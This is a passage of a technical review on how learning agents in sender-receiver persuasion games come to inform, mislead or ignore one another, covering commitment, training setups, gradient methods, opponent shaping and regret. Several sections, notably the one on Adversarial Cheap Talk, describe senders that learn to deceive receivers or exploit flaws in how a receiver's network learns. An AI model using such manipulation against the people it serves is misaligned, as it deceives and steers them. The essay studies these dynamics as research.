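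Evidence that the sender cannot forge is another substitute for commitment. Arieli and Stewart consider a sender that secretly runs some number of tests and discloses only the results it likes. In one example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the customer buys only if the chance that it is good is at least 3/4. A committed seller would use a single test that good products always pass and bad ones pass a third of the time. Without commitment, the seller can always run one test and has an even chance of being able to run each further one. It can use a stricter test, which bad products pass only a fifth of the time, repeat it as often as possible and disclose a pass if there is one. Bad products again end up with a pass a third of the time, so the customer still buys after seeing a pass and the seller earns the full commitment payoff. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*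 (2026), which studies a similar problem, reports that limited commitment can lower the sender's payoff, but only when the receiver is unsure how many experiments the sender can run.

Commitment does not have to be perfect. Arieli and Stewart mention a model by Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin in which the sender can, with some probability, freely change the message. In the letter game, suppose the professor is free to ignore the rule 20 per cent of the time and then recommends everyone. The professor can compensate with a stricter rule for the rest of the time, recommending only 37.5 per cent of weak students. Overall, half of the weak students still get a recommendation, and the professor still earns 2/3. This works as long as the chance of ignoring the rule is no more than one half. Above that, more than half of the weak students get a recommendation even if the rule excludes them all, and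 the recruiter hires nobody.

Software seems to offer the most literal form of commitment, since a program that nobody can alter during a run has to follow its policy. Dughmi suggests that a sender could publish its source code and let receivers check it over time with statistical tests or audits. But the theory also requires the receiver to know the policy and be sure that the published code is the code in use. A sender that is still learning may keep its policy fixed for only one round or one batch of rounds. If the receiver is still following its advice, the next update can move the policy towards recommending everyone.

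## How are these agents set up and trained?

Before training starts, the experimenter chooses the game, the kind of message, the learning rule and the order in which the agents adapt. These choices partly determine whether a learning sender ends up more like a professor bound by a rule or an analyst engaged in cheap talk. Some of them can also remove the conflict of interest by accident.

### The game

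*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) uses a guessing game on a circle. The sender's target is a random angle, and the receiver's target lies *b* degrees further round. The sender sees its own target and sends a message. The receiver sees neither target and guesses an angle. Each agent's loss is the angle between that guess and its own target. A circle has no end points, so the conflict is the same in every state. But Condorelli and Furlan point out that there is no available characterisation of this game's equilibria, which leaves no theoretical benchmark for what the agents learn. They instead use the Crawford and Sobel game, replacing its continuous line with *n* evenly spaced states, *n* messages and 2*n* − 1 actions.

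*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) studies a game in which both agents have private information and both act. They divide up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each agent has a hidden value from 0 to 10 for each kind of item. They take turns proposing a split until one accepts the other's latest proposal, and both earn nothing if they run out of turns. A fixed limit of ten turns favoured the first agent, which could wait and then make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept. Cao and colleagues therefore vary the limit randomly between four and ten, although Noukhovitch and colleagues found that this did not remove the advantage in their own version of the game.

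Grid worlds add a sequence of moves. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, the receiver moves around a ten-by-ten grid that always contains one apple and one diamond. The receiver earns 1 for an apple and nothing for a diamond, while the sender earns cos θ for an apple and sin θ for a diamond. At θ = 60°, the sender earns 0.5 for an apple and 0.87 for a diamond. In a smaller grid world from Lin and colleagues, the receiver sees only its own position. At every step, the receiver incurs a penalty for its distance from a green apple, and the sender incurs one for the receiver's distance from a red apple.

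| Game | What sets the divergence | Least conflict | Most conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing on a circle | angle *b* between the targets | 0° | 180° |
| Discretised cheap talk | bias *b* | 0 | no upper limit |
| Recommendation letter | the professor gains from every hire, the recruiter only from strong students | strong student | weak student |
| Negotiation | private values, drawn afresh for each game | each values different items | both value the items in the same proportions |
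| Apples and diamonds | angle θ between the agents' rewards | 0° | 180° |
| Red and green apples | positions of the two apples | same direction | opposite directions |

The two angles in the table are not comparable. At *b* = 90°, the sender does no better when the receiver hits its own target than when the receiver guesses at random. At θ = 90°, the sender neither gains nor loses from apples, and it conflicts with the receiver only over how the receiver spends its time.

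### The message

When messages are discrete, the sender's neural network assigns a probability to each token in a fixed vocabulary and samples one. As in Lewis's game, the resulting code is arbitrary. In the letter game of Lin and colleagues, for example, some trained pairs used 1 for strong students and others used 0.

With a real-valued message, the network instead outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve and sends a number drawn from it. Similar states can then produce similar numbers, which may help the receiver infer the state even when this works against the sender's goal. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that their version of this channel mostly favoured the receiver.

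A recommended action has a meaning from the start. The sender in the apple and diamond game is also given the best route for itself and the best route for the receiver. It learns only the probability *p* of recommending the receiver's best move instead of its own. This keeps learning manageable, but the sender can't learn a subtler rule, such as being honest only when the apple is close.

Negotiating agents can exchange proposals, strings of arbitrary symbols, or both. A proposal binds the agent that makes it if the other accepts, whereas the strings are nonbinding, which game theorists call "cheap talk".

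Words in text also already have meanings. Cheng and colleagues prompt a language model to persuade a receiver with a written argument, but instruct it to present only evidence it has seen. Their setup is therefore more about selecting evidence than inventing it freely.

### The learning rule

A *bandit* algorithm chooses repeatedly from a fixed list of options and estimates what each one pays. For the professor in *Information and Contract Design*, each option is a complete rule, such as "recommend every strong student and 45 per cent of weak ones". The probability for strong students can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the probability for weak students can be any multiple of 0.05, which gives 63 rules. In its basic form, the algorithm picks the rule *k* with the highest value of

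average reward of *k* + *c* √(ln *n* / *n*ₖ),

where *n* counts all choices so far, *n*ₖ counts the choices of *k*, and *c* sets the amount of exploration. The second term favours rules that the professor has rarely tried. The professor's version also gives older rewards less weight, which helps when the recruiter's responses are changing.

*Tabular Q-learning* works one decision at a time. Each agent of Condorelli and Furlan keeps a table of estimates Q(*s*, *a*) of what choice *a* earns in situation *s*. For the sender, the situation is the state and the choice is a message. For the receiver, the situation is the message and the choice is an action. After earning a reward *r*, each agent updates only the entry it has just used:

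Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* − Q(*s*, *a*)]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new reward. The agent then chooses *a* with probability proportional to exp(Q(*s*, *a*)/τ), where the *temperature* τ controls exploration.

In one example, the states are 0, 0.5 and 1, there are three messages, and the actions are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The bias is 0.1, α is 0.1, and every estimate starts at −0.05. In state 0.5, the sender happens to send message B and the receiver happens to choose action 0.75.

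- The sender wanted 0.6 and earns −(0.75 − 0.6)² = −0.0225. Its estimate for B in state 0.5 rises to −0.05 + 0.1 × 0.0275 = −0.04725.
- The receiver wanted 0.5 and earns −(0.75 − 0.5)² = −0.0625. Its estimate for 0.75 after B falls to −0.05 − 0.1 × 0.0125 = −0.05125.

At a temperature of 0.01, the update raises the sender's probability of sending B in state 0.5 from 33 to 40 per cent and lowers the receiver's probability of answering B with 0.75 from 20 to 18 per cent. The response that made the sender more likely to send B is therefore less likely to recur. At a temperature of 0.1, the same update would move each probability by less than one percentage point. Condorelli and Furlan start at 0.1 and lower the temperature after every round, so the agents gradually stop exploring.

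Calvano and colleagues give the full Q-learning rule, which adds β max Q(*s*′, *a*′) to the reward, where *s*′ is the next state and β is a discount factor. They set β to zero in their main model because the agents' actions do not affect the next state. In a grid world, the agents' actions do affect the next state, because advice influences where the receiver stands later.

Tables become impractical when there are many situations, so experimenters use neural networks and adjust their weights *w*. The *policy gradient* rule known as REINFORCE is

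*w* ← *w* + η (*r* − *r̄*) ∇ log π(*m* | θ),

where θ is now the state, η is the step size, *r̄* is an average of past rewards, and ∇ log π(*m* | θ) is the direction that makes message *m* more likely in state θ. A message that earns more than average becomes more likely, and one that earns less becomes less likely. Cao and colleagues also reward randomness in the policy itself to keep the agents exploring.

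An *actor-critic* method replaces *r* − *r̄* with a learned estimate of how much better the choice was than the agent's usual result in the same situation. Lin and colleagues train their receiver this way. In the guessing game, the receiver needs no such estimate, because its loss changes smoothly with its guess and it can calculate directly which way to adjust the guess. The sender in that game uses REINFORCE and learns only how well the message it sent turned out.

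### Should gradients pass between the agents?

A *gradient* measures how much an agent's loss changes when each of its network's weights changes slightly. A sampled token interrupts this calculation because it jumps between values rather than changing gradually. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways of dealing with this.

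In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), each agent treats sending a message as another action and uses Q-learning to estimate its value. No gradient passes between the agents. Foerster and colleagues explain that learning this way is hard because a useful message brings no reward unless the other agent interprets it correctly, so the sender may stop using it too soon.

During training, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) replaces the token with a real number, adds noise and squeezes the result into the range 0 to 1. The receiver's error gradient can flow back through the channel into the sender's network, so training can adjust the sender's messages to reduce that error. After training, the sender transmits 1 if its number is positive and 0 otherwise. Lazaridou and Baroni observe that a continuous channel like this effectively turns the two agents into one large network.

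Foerster and colleagues gave all the agents the same reward. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) notes that early tests of RIAL and DIAL used only fully cooperative tasks with few agents. DIAL would train the sender to serve the receiver even if the two were rivals. When Lin and colleagues applied DIAL to the letter game, the professor learned to write honest letters, which is best for the recruiter.

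A later technique keeps a vocabulary of tokens but makes the choice among them smooth. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, add a random number *gᵢ* to the logarithm of each token's probability π*ᵢ*. Picking the token with the highest total is equivalent to drawing from the original probabilities. During training, a weighted mixture replaces that single pick:

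*yᵢ* = exp((log π*ᵢ* + *gᵢ*)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + *gⱼ*)/τ)

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random numbers are 0.2, 1.0 and −0.3. When each random number is added to the log of its token's probability, the second token has the highest total. At a temperature of 1, the mixture is 39 per cent the first token, 52 per cent the second and 9 per cent the third. At a temperature of 0.1, the second token makes up 95 per cent of it. The mixture changes smoothly with the probabilities, so gradients can pass through it.

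A "straight-through" version sends the single token but calculates the gradient as if it had sent the mixture, so the gradient is somewhat wrong on average. According to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), a lower temperature reduces this bias but makes the estimates noisier. REINFORCE doesn't have this bias, but its estimates are noisy enough to slow learning.

A sender that uses Gumbel-Softmax to reduce its own loss stays self-interested, unlike one trained with DIAL, but it learns how the receiver would react to any small change in its messages. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this an unfair advantage and avoid it. Lin and colleagues, whose signalling gradient needs this access to the receiver, reply that the receiver is only a practice partner in a simulation and that the trained sender should be able to persuade any rational receiver. Their own results weaken this defence, because different runs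 produced opposite codes, so a professor from one run could mislead a recruiter from another without either intending it. The access is reasonable for studying how well a sender could exploit a receiver it knows thoroughly, but not whether two independent agents would start to communicate.

### Who adapts, and when

When both agents learn at once, each faces an environment that keeps changing. Garrido-Merchán stresses that treating the other agent as part of the environment is strictly correct only while that agent's policy is fixed. Condorelli and Furlan's agents are therefore not guaranteed to settle. They stop a run when both policies have changed by less than 0.1 per cent for 10,000 consecutive rounds, or after ten million rounds.

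The agents can also take turns learning. *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication* (2021) includes a method in which one agent learns while the other stays frozen, and then they swap. This suits the cooperative games in that paper, but in the High and Low game, long turns would probably lead to babbling because each agent would have time to learn its full best response.

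The professor in *Information and Contract Design* commits to a rule for 50 letters at a time, and the recruiter sees the rule. Once the recruiter has learned to respond, the professor gets no reward for recommending everyone and can compare that with the reward from a more selective rule. This setup is close to the theory of commitment.

In Calvano and colleagues' model, the receiver also knows the sender's current policy and immediately gives its best response to it. This is still cheap talk, because when the sender tries an unusual message, the receiver can't tell that it is an experiment and responds as if the sender were following its usual policy. The sender therefore measures its reward for a false message before the receiver adjusts. A professor who learned this way would drift towards recommending everyone, as in the letter game without commitment.

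### Setups that only look competitive

In *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018) train predators to find a prey that stands still and can only choose whether to broadcast. Each agent has its own reward, but predators and prey share the same network weights, so training one side also changes the other. For example, when the predators cooperated and talked freely, the prey also broadcast at first and took longer to fall silent. It learned silence easily when the predators had no reason to talk. Noukhovitch and colleagues add that the "mixed" version contains no real competition and that the agents in the competitive version end up hardly communicating.

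Sharing rewards changes the game the agents play. Cao and colleagues write an agent's reward as α*R*_A + β*R*_B, where *R*_A is its own payoff and *R*_B is its partner's. Selfish agents have α = 1 and β = 0, and "prosocial" agents have both set to 1. A professor with α = 1 would earn 1 − β when the recruiter hired a weak student. The professor's incentive to mislead shrinks as β grows and disappears at β = 1, even though the original payoffs still diverge.

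Cooperation can also enter through the choice of training settings. For each value of *b*, Noukhovitch and colleagues try 100 combinations of settings, such as learning rates and vocabulary sizes, and report the one with the lowest total loss. This search can show that communication is possible, but not that it is typical. The total also doesn't show how the loss is divided between the agents. With targets 60° apart, losses of 0° and 60° have the same total as losses of 30° and 30°. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore suggest adding the squares of the losses, which favours the even split because its sum is 1,800 rather than 3,600.

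Agents can also appear to communicate through messages when the information travels by another route. A receiver that can watch the sender move around a grid may learn more from the sender's path than from its messages, and a visible proposal in a negotiation reveals something about what the proposer values. The guessing game avoids this problem because messages are the receiver's only source of information. A receiver that learns nothing misses either target by 90° on average, so a lower average loss for either agent is evidence that the messages are informative. Lazaridou and Baroni warn that in richer environments, a drop in performance after removing the channel does not prove that the agents were communicating, because the channel's extra network capacity may have helped them learn.

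## How does a sender learn to steer a receiver?

Agents that repeat whatever earned them a reward can arrive at a shared code in Lewis's game, but the same kind of learning tends to destroy a shared code in the letter game.

Suppose the professor can send 1 or 0, and the recruiter currently hires with probability 0.9 after a 1 and 0.1 after a 0. If the professor sends 1 for a fraction *x* of the strong students and a fraction *q* of the weak ones, the professor earns on average

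0.1 + 0.8(*x*/3 + 2*q*/3).

Raising *x* by one percentage point adds about 0.0027 to this, and raising *q* by one point adds about 0.0053, because there are twice as many weak students as strong ones. A professor who follows the reward therefore raises both, until a 1 carries no information about the student. The recruiter then learns to refuse everyone. After that, every message earns the professor 0, so the rewards no longer favor any message over another.

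The messages may also never acquire a meaning. Both agents start out acting almost at random, and random letters give the recruiter no reason to hire anyone. Lin and colleagues stress that the sender has to find an informative policy quickly, before the receiver learns to ignore the messages.

### Adding the receiver's interests to the learning rule

Lin and colleagues designed their method for what they call a Markov signalling game, which extends the letter game to many steps. At each step, the receiver chooses an action based on the sender's message and its own partial view of the state. That action affects the next state and both agents' rewards. The same two agents play throughout, and the sender does not announce a policy in advance.

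The sender learns from what Lin and colleagues call the *signalling gradient*. Leaving out the receiver's own observation, it is proportional to

E[*S*(θ, *a*) (∇ log σ(*m* | θ) + ∇ log ρ(*a* | *m*))].

Here σ and ρ are the policies of the sender and the receiver, and *S*(θ, *a*) is the sender's expected total reward after action *a* in state θ. Both gradients are with respect to the sender's weights. The first is the REINFORCE term, which makes well-rewarded messages more likely. Lin and colleagues add the second term to account for the message's effect on the receiver's action.

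On its own, this gradient still serves only the sender's reward. The method therefore adds a version of the obedience constraint. For every pair of messages *m* and *m*′, it requires

*C*(*m*, *m*′) = Σ_θ *d*(θ) σ(*m* | θ) Σ_a [ρ(*a* | *m*) − ρ(*a* | *m*′)] *R*(θ, *a*) ≥ 0,

where *d*(θ) is how often state θ occurs and *R* is the receiver's expected total reward. When the sender sends *m*, the receiver's usual response to *m* must pay the receiver at least as much as its usual response to *m*′ would.

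If the recruiter always hires after a 1 and never after a 0, *C*(1, 0) is *x*/3 − 2*q*/3, the same as in the original obedience constraint. The new version also works when messages are not recommendations and when the receiver's responses are partly random. Lin and colleagues prefer messages that describe the state because they think a learning receiver would soon stop following a sender that sometimes recommended the wrong action. Their letter experiment doesn't test this idea, since it uses two messages for two actions.

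The sender updates its weights *w* by

*w* ← *w* + ∇*V* + Σ λ ∇ min{0, *C*(*m*, *m*′)},

where *V* is its expected reward and the sum covers all pairs of messages. A constraint that holds adds nothing. A violated one pushes the sender back with a strength λ that the experimenter fixes beforehand. Lin and colleagues also tried adjusting λ during training, but this worked less well.

In the letter game, as long as the recruiter follows the letters, the professor's reward rises by 2/3 for each unit of *q*. Once *q* passes one half, the penalty subtracts 2λ/3 per unit. If λ is above 1, the penalty outweighs the reward and pushes *q* back towards one half, the professor's best rate under commitment.

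The penalty can prevent babbling only if it takes effect while the recruiter still distinguishes between the messages. Once the recruiter responds the same way to both, the difference ρ(*a* | *m*) − ρ(*a* | *m*′) is zero, and so is the penalty, which means it can't end babbling that has already begun.

The penalty in Lin and colleagues' method has much of the same effect as assuming commitment, although they say the method removes the need for that assumption. The penalty stops the professor from exploiting a recruiter who follows the letters. Without it, the professor would recommend everyone, so the result is not an equilibrium of the game with free messages.

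A margin ε makes the sender more honest by requiring the constraints to hold by at least ε. Applied to *C*(1, 0) alone, a margin of 0.1 would require 1/3 − 2*q*/3 ≥ 0.1 and so reduce the highest permitted *q* from 0.5 to 0.35. Lin and colleagues measure honesty as the probability of sending a 1 for a strong student minus the probability of sending a 1 for a weak one. Honesty rose with both ε and λ, which the experimenter sets, then levelled off at a high value once ε reached about 0.15 or λ about 3.75.

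### What the comparison found

Lin and colleagues compared their full method with versions that lacked one or both of its parts, and with DIAL, which trains the sender on the receiver's error. They ran each method at least 15 times and included the failed runs in the results.

| Method | Receiver's term in the gradient | Constraints | Outcome of the letter game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | no | no | babbling, both earn about 0 |
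| Signalling gradient | yes | no | babbling, both earn about 0 |
| Policy gradient with constraints | no | yes | sender's optimum, about 2/3 and 0 |
| Signalling gradient with constraints | yes | yes | sender's optimum, about 2/3 and 0 |
| DIAL | replaced by the receiver's error gradient | no | honesty, 1/3 each |

The constraints made the whole difference between babbling and persuasion here, and the receiver's term made almost none.

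The result was different in the grid world with red and green apples, where the receiver's term improved the sender's results considerably. Lin and colleagues call this task Reaching Goals and ran it on maps of three by three and five by five squares, with 50 moves per episode. An apple reappears elsewhere once the receiver reaches it, so every detour to the sender's red apple delays the receiver. Lin and colleagues suggest that a sender could succeed by usually directing the receiver to the red apple but letting it go to the green one when that is closer.

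These receivers were also very impatient. Lin and colleagues report a discount factor of 0.1, so a reward one step away counted for a tenth as much as an immediate one. Later runs used values up to 0.8. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about patient receivers that refuse good advice to force greater honesty.

### Is the ordinary gradient biased?

Lin and colleagues explain the value of the receiver's term by arguing that a sender gets a biased gradient if it treats a message as an ordinary action. This claim is wrong for discrete messages and a fixed receiver. They repeated it in a talk in March 2024, and apparently no one has published a correction or reply.

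In a one-step game, the sender's expected reward is

*V* = Σ_θ p(θ) Σ_m σ(*m* | θ) Σ_a ρ(*a* | *m*) *s*(θ, *a*),

where *s*(θ, *a*) is its payoff. The sender's weights appear only in σ. Changing them changes how often the sender sends a given token, but not how a fixed receiver responds to that token. The term ∇ log ρ(*a* | *m*) is therefore zero, which leaves

∇*V* = E[*Q*(θ, *m*) ∇ log σ(*m* | θ)], with *Q*(θ, *m*) = Σ_a ρ(*a* | *m*) *s*(θ, *a*).

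This is the ordinary policy gradient. The receiver's behaviour is already part of *Q*, the average reward that a message brings. In the letter example at the start of this section, the formula gives a slope of (2/3)(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.533 for *q*, which matches the gain of 0.0053 per percentage point. The same argument applies to games with many steps if *Q* includes later rewards.

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) prove a general version of this result in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*. When a program samples one random quantity and then a second that depends on it, the gradient for weights that affect only the first doesn't include the second's probabilities, so a learner doesn't need them to estimate that gradient.

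The receiver's term is nonzero only if the message changes smoothly with the sender's weights, as it does with the Gumbel-Softmax technique that Lin and colleagues use. But then the receiver's term and the sender's own term both estimate the same effect, so adding them roughly doubles the gradient instead of removing a bias. Schulman and colleagues note that estimates that pass through a smooth variable tend to be less noisy. This may be why the extra term helped in the grid world, though Lin and colleagues did not test this.

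Neither the ordinary gradient nor the signalling gradient accounts for how the sender's current policy will affect what the receiver learns next. Lin and colleagues leave this for future work.

### Rewarding influence itself

A sender that babbles earns the same whatever it sends. One remedy is to pay it a bonus whenever its message changes what the receiver does. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the sender the reward α*e* + β*c*, where *e* is its ordinary reward and α and β are weights. For a single receiver, the influence bonus is

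*c* = Σ_a ρ(*a* | *m*) log [ρ(*a* | *m*)/ρ̄(*a*)].

The sender computes ρ̄ by averaging the receiver's responses over every message it could have sent. If the recruiter hires with probability 0.9 after a 1 and 0.1 after a 0, and both messages are equally likely, the average is 0.5 and the bonus is about 0.53 bits. The bonus is zero if the recruiter ignores the messages. Averaged over many rounds, it measures how much information the messages carry about the receiver's actions.

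Jaques and colleagues tested the bonus in two games in which agents gather apples that can run out if everyone acts selfishly. Agents with the bonus learned faster and collected more apples in total for most of training. In one of the games, the best setting for the message policy was α = 0, so the sender learned what to say from influence alone. In a separate experiment without a message channel, one agent began to move only when it was going for an apple, so a nearby agent could tell from the movement that there was an apple outside its view.

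Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could influence others through its actions in ways that don't help them. They argue that messages avoid this problem, because a receiver trained on its own reward will respond only to useful information. But although a receiver that has learned to respond well does no worse than if it ignored the messages, it may gain almost nothing from them.

In the letter game, the bonus does little to distinguish helping the recruiter from exploiting it. If the recruiter follows every letter, honest letters get a third of the students hired and the professor's best rule gets two thirds hired, but both earn an average bonus of 0.92 bits. Any policy that the recruiter follows earns the maximum bonus, 1 bit, if it gets exactly half of the students hired. One such policy recommends every strong student and a quarter of the weak ones, which earns the recruiter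 1/6. Another recommends three quarters of the strong students and three eighths of the weak ones, which earns the recruiter nothing. Adding the professor's own reward would only favour more hiring.

The apple games could not reveal this weakness because everyone in them benefits from more cooperation. Lin and colleagues present their constraints partly as a way to supply what the influence bonus lacks.

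### Shaping what the receiver learns

A sender can also take into account that the receiver is learning. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), known as LOLA, introduced this approach for games in general. An ordinary learner improves *V*₁(*w*₁, *w*₂), its expected reward given both agents' current weights. A LOLA learner instead improves

*V*₁(*w*₁, *w*₂ + Δ*w*₂),

where Δ*w*₂ is the step that the other agent is about to take to raise its own reward. This step depends on *w*₁, so the learner can adjust *w*₁ to steer it.

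In the letter game, suppose the professor always recommends strong students, and the recruiter hires with probability *h* after a recommendation and never otherwise. The recruiter's reward is *h*(1 − 2*q*)/3, so a learning step of size δ changes *h* by δ(1 − 2*q*)/3. At *q* = 1/2, the slope of an ordinary professor's reward with respect to *q* is 2*h*/3, so the professor raises *q*. A LOLA professor subtracts 4δ/9 from this slope because more false letters would reduce the recruiter's trust. With *h* = 0.5 and δ = 1, the slope is −0.11, and the professor becomes more honest. With δ = 0.1, the slope is +0.29, and the professor still raises *q*. Looking one step ahead therefore restrains the professor only if the recruiter adjusts quickly.

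The best-known result for LOLA comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains in any single round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes how self-interested LOLA agents reached the best outcome for both by learning tit for tat, which means cooperating after the other player cooperates and defecting after it defects.

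LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner. When both agents use LOLA, each acts as if the other will give way, which *COLA* (2022) describes as "arrogant" behaviour. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces some of LOLA's failures to this assumption and combines LOLA with a more stable rule. *LOQA* (2024) lists several such revisions. LOLA also needs the other agent's weights or an estimate of them, a demanding requirement for a sender that sees only the receiver's actions.

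*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removes that requirement and looks ahead over the receiver's whole training. The receiver already sees the complete state, so the messages give it no new information. The sender only adds a few numbers to what the receiver observes, following a fixed rule that assigns one message to each state. It cannot hide anything, change the rewards or see the receiver's actions during training.

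Lu and colleagues prove that such a sender has no effect on a receiver that learns with a table, if the receiver initially treats all messages alike. Each state always comes with the same message, so the message only relabels that state's row in the table. They also prove that a receiver whose learning method is guaranteed to find the best policy will still find it, though perhaps more slowly.

Neural networks have no such protection, because an update for one state also changes the network's behaviour in others. Lu and colleagues exploit this by training many receivers from scratch under slightly different senders, then shifting the sender's weights towards the versions that did best. They trained more than eight million receivers for a simple pole-balancing task. The resulting senders could slow the receiver's learning, or speed it up if rewarded for helping.

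In another experiment, the receiver learned to move a robot arm to a blue circle while the sender's messages created misleading associations in the receiver's network. After training, the sender used a second set of messages to exploit these associations and make the arm reach for a yellow circle instead. This differs from persuasion because the sender relied on flaws in how the receiver learned, and a rational receiver would have ignored the messages.

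### Learning to persuade an unknown receiver

Other research still assumes commitment but has the sender learn what will persuade the receiver. Mistakes can sharply reduce the sender's payoff. In the letter game, for instance, the professor's payoff drops from 2/3 to 0 once *q* passes one half. In *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that such jumps are a general feature of these games. Just below a jump, the gradient still points towards it. With several senders, even finding one sender's best response is computationally intractable in general. Hossain and colleagues therefore train a neural network to reproduce the jumps and use it to search for policies that no sender can improve by a small change.

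Researchers judge a learning sender by its *regret*, the amount it loses by not knowing the best policy from the start. Over *T* rounds, this is

*R*_T = *T* *V** − E[Σ_t *V*(σ_t)],

where *V** is the best possible average payoff per round and σ_t is the policy the sender uses in round *t*. A professor who earns nothing from the first 100 letters and 0.65 from each of the next 9,900 has a regret of about 232, or 0.023 per letter. If regret grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

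Wu and colleagues study regret in a *Markov persuasion process*, which models cases like their example of a ride-sharing platform. At each step, the sender commits to a policy and meets a new receiver who cares only about the current step. The receiver's action affects the next state, so the sender must plan ahead. They don't model a single far-sighted receiver because approximating the best policy for persuading one is known to be intractable.

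In this model, the sender starts without knowing its own payoffs, how states follow one another or how likely each outcome is. It is optimistic about uncertain payoffs, which encourages it to try new things, but cautious about probabilities, choosing only policies that would persuade the receiver under every plausible estimate. For example, a professor who knows only that between 31.3 and 35.3 per cent of students are strong should recommend at most 45.6 per cent of the weak ones. Recommending that many earns the professor about 0.64 if the true figure is one third, and avoids the risk of failing to persuade and earning 0. The sender's regret grows roughly in proportion to √*T*.

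In *Learning to Design Information*, Li and Lin (2025) consider a sender who does not know the receiver's initial belief, which may be wrong. If a recruiter hires when the professor recommends half of the weak students, the recruiter must initially believe that at least a third of students are strong. If the recruiter refuses when the professor recommends three quarters of the weak students, the recruiter must initially believe that fewer than 3/7 of students are strong. The professor can keep narrowing the range in this way, but a recruiter who stays for many rounds could refuse on purpose to appear more sceptical and get more honest letters.

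Li and Lin counter this by delaying the effect of each response on later policies. If the recruiter values each round at 90 per cent of the one before, a benefit 50 rounds away is worth only about half a per cent of an immediate one, so the recruiter rarely has reason to accept an immediate loss to mislead the professor. Once the sender's estimate of the receiver's belief is accurate enough, the sender switches to a policy that also works for nearby beliefs. Even compared with a sender that knows the belief from the start and can plan rewards and punishments over all the rounds, its regret grows no faster than log² *T*, far more slowly than √*T*. The method depends on the receiver being less patient than the sender.

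*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) studies a receiver with another source of information, such as a customer who reads reviews that the seller's platform can't see. In each round, the sender announces a policy, observes the state and sends a message. The receiver combines the message with a private signal by Bayes' rule and chooses between two actions. The sender sees the action but never the private signal. It knows the prior, both agents' payoffs and the number of possible private signals, but not how those signals depend on the state.

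Suppose the recruiter also interviews each student, and 80 per cent of strong students pass but only 40 per cent of weak ones. Passing doubles the odds that a student is strong, and failing divides them by three. If a letter raises the recruiter's belief that a student is strong to at least 1/3 but below 3/4, the recruiter hires the student only if they pass. At 3/4 or above, the recruiter hires the student either way. As the professor tries letters that produce higher beliefs, the share of strong students hired jumps from 0 to 80 per cent and then to 100, while the share of weak students hired jumps from 0 to 40 per cent and then to 100. The professor can work out how accurate the interview is from the positions and sizes of these jumps.

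Vurankaya and Topcu search for such jumps and then commit to a cautious policy for the remaining rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret grows no faster than *T*^(3/4). Over a million rounds, this rate gives an average loss of about 0.03 per round, ignoring constants, compared with 0.001 for √*T*. The number of trial rounds stays manageable as states and private signals are added, but calculating the final policy can take exponentially long. The guarantee also requires the receiver to strictly prefer one of the two actions in every state.

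Earlier work assumed that the sender was the receiver's only source of information. Vurankaya and Topcu cite Castiglioni and colleagues, whose sender knows the possible types of receiver but not which one it will meet next, and Bacchiocchi and colleagues, whose sender knows neither the prior nor the receiver's payoffs. They also cite a 2026 result by Bollini and colleagues that learning with vanishing average regret is generally impossible in a related class of games where the learner sees only the other player's actions. Vurankaya and Topcu's sender avoids this problem because it also sees the state, which is correlated with the receiver's private signal.

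## How do receivers come to follow, discount or ignore messages?

Suppose that acting on a message gains the receiver *G* if the message is right and costs it *L* if the message is wrong. Acting then pays if the probability that the message is right is at least

*L* / (*G* + *L*).

In the letter game, *G* and *L* are both 1, which gives the recruiter's threshold of one half.

A reinforcement learner can reach the same decision without knowing the professor's rule or calculating any probabilities. It keeps an estimate of the average reward for hiring a student with a 1 and compares this with the 0 it gets for refusing. The receiver's trust in a message is its estimate of the reward for following it. In this example, the average reward for hiring is positive exactly when more than half of the students with a 1 are strong.

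This estimate is noisy. If the professor recommends 45 per cent of the weak students, the average reward for hiring a recommended student is about 0.05, but each hire yields either 1 or −1. A recruiter who used Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 and hired every recommended student would have an estimate below zero about 40 per cent of the time. This would fall to less than 10 per cent if the professor recommended only a quarter of the weak students.

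Mistaken distrust also lasts longer than mistaken trust. A recruiter who trusts bad letters keeps hiring, loses money and learns that the letters are unreliable. But refusing a student earns the recruiter 0 whatever the student's ability, so a recruiter who stops hiring after a run of bad luck learns nothing more about the letters. If the professor then became completely honest, the recruiter would find out only by hiring someone as an experiment.

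A sender therefore has reason to leave the receiver a clear gain. In *The Signaler-Responder Game* (2024), which studies learners that use Thompson sampling, a bandit method, communication emerges only if signalling and responding each bring a net reward. A professor who follows the best rule exactly leaves the recruiter with no net reward.

Receivers can also discount every message by a fixed amount. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, model a receiver whose belief is

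(1 − *w*) × prior + *w* × Bayesian belief,

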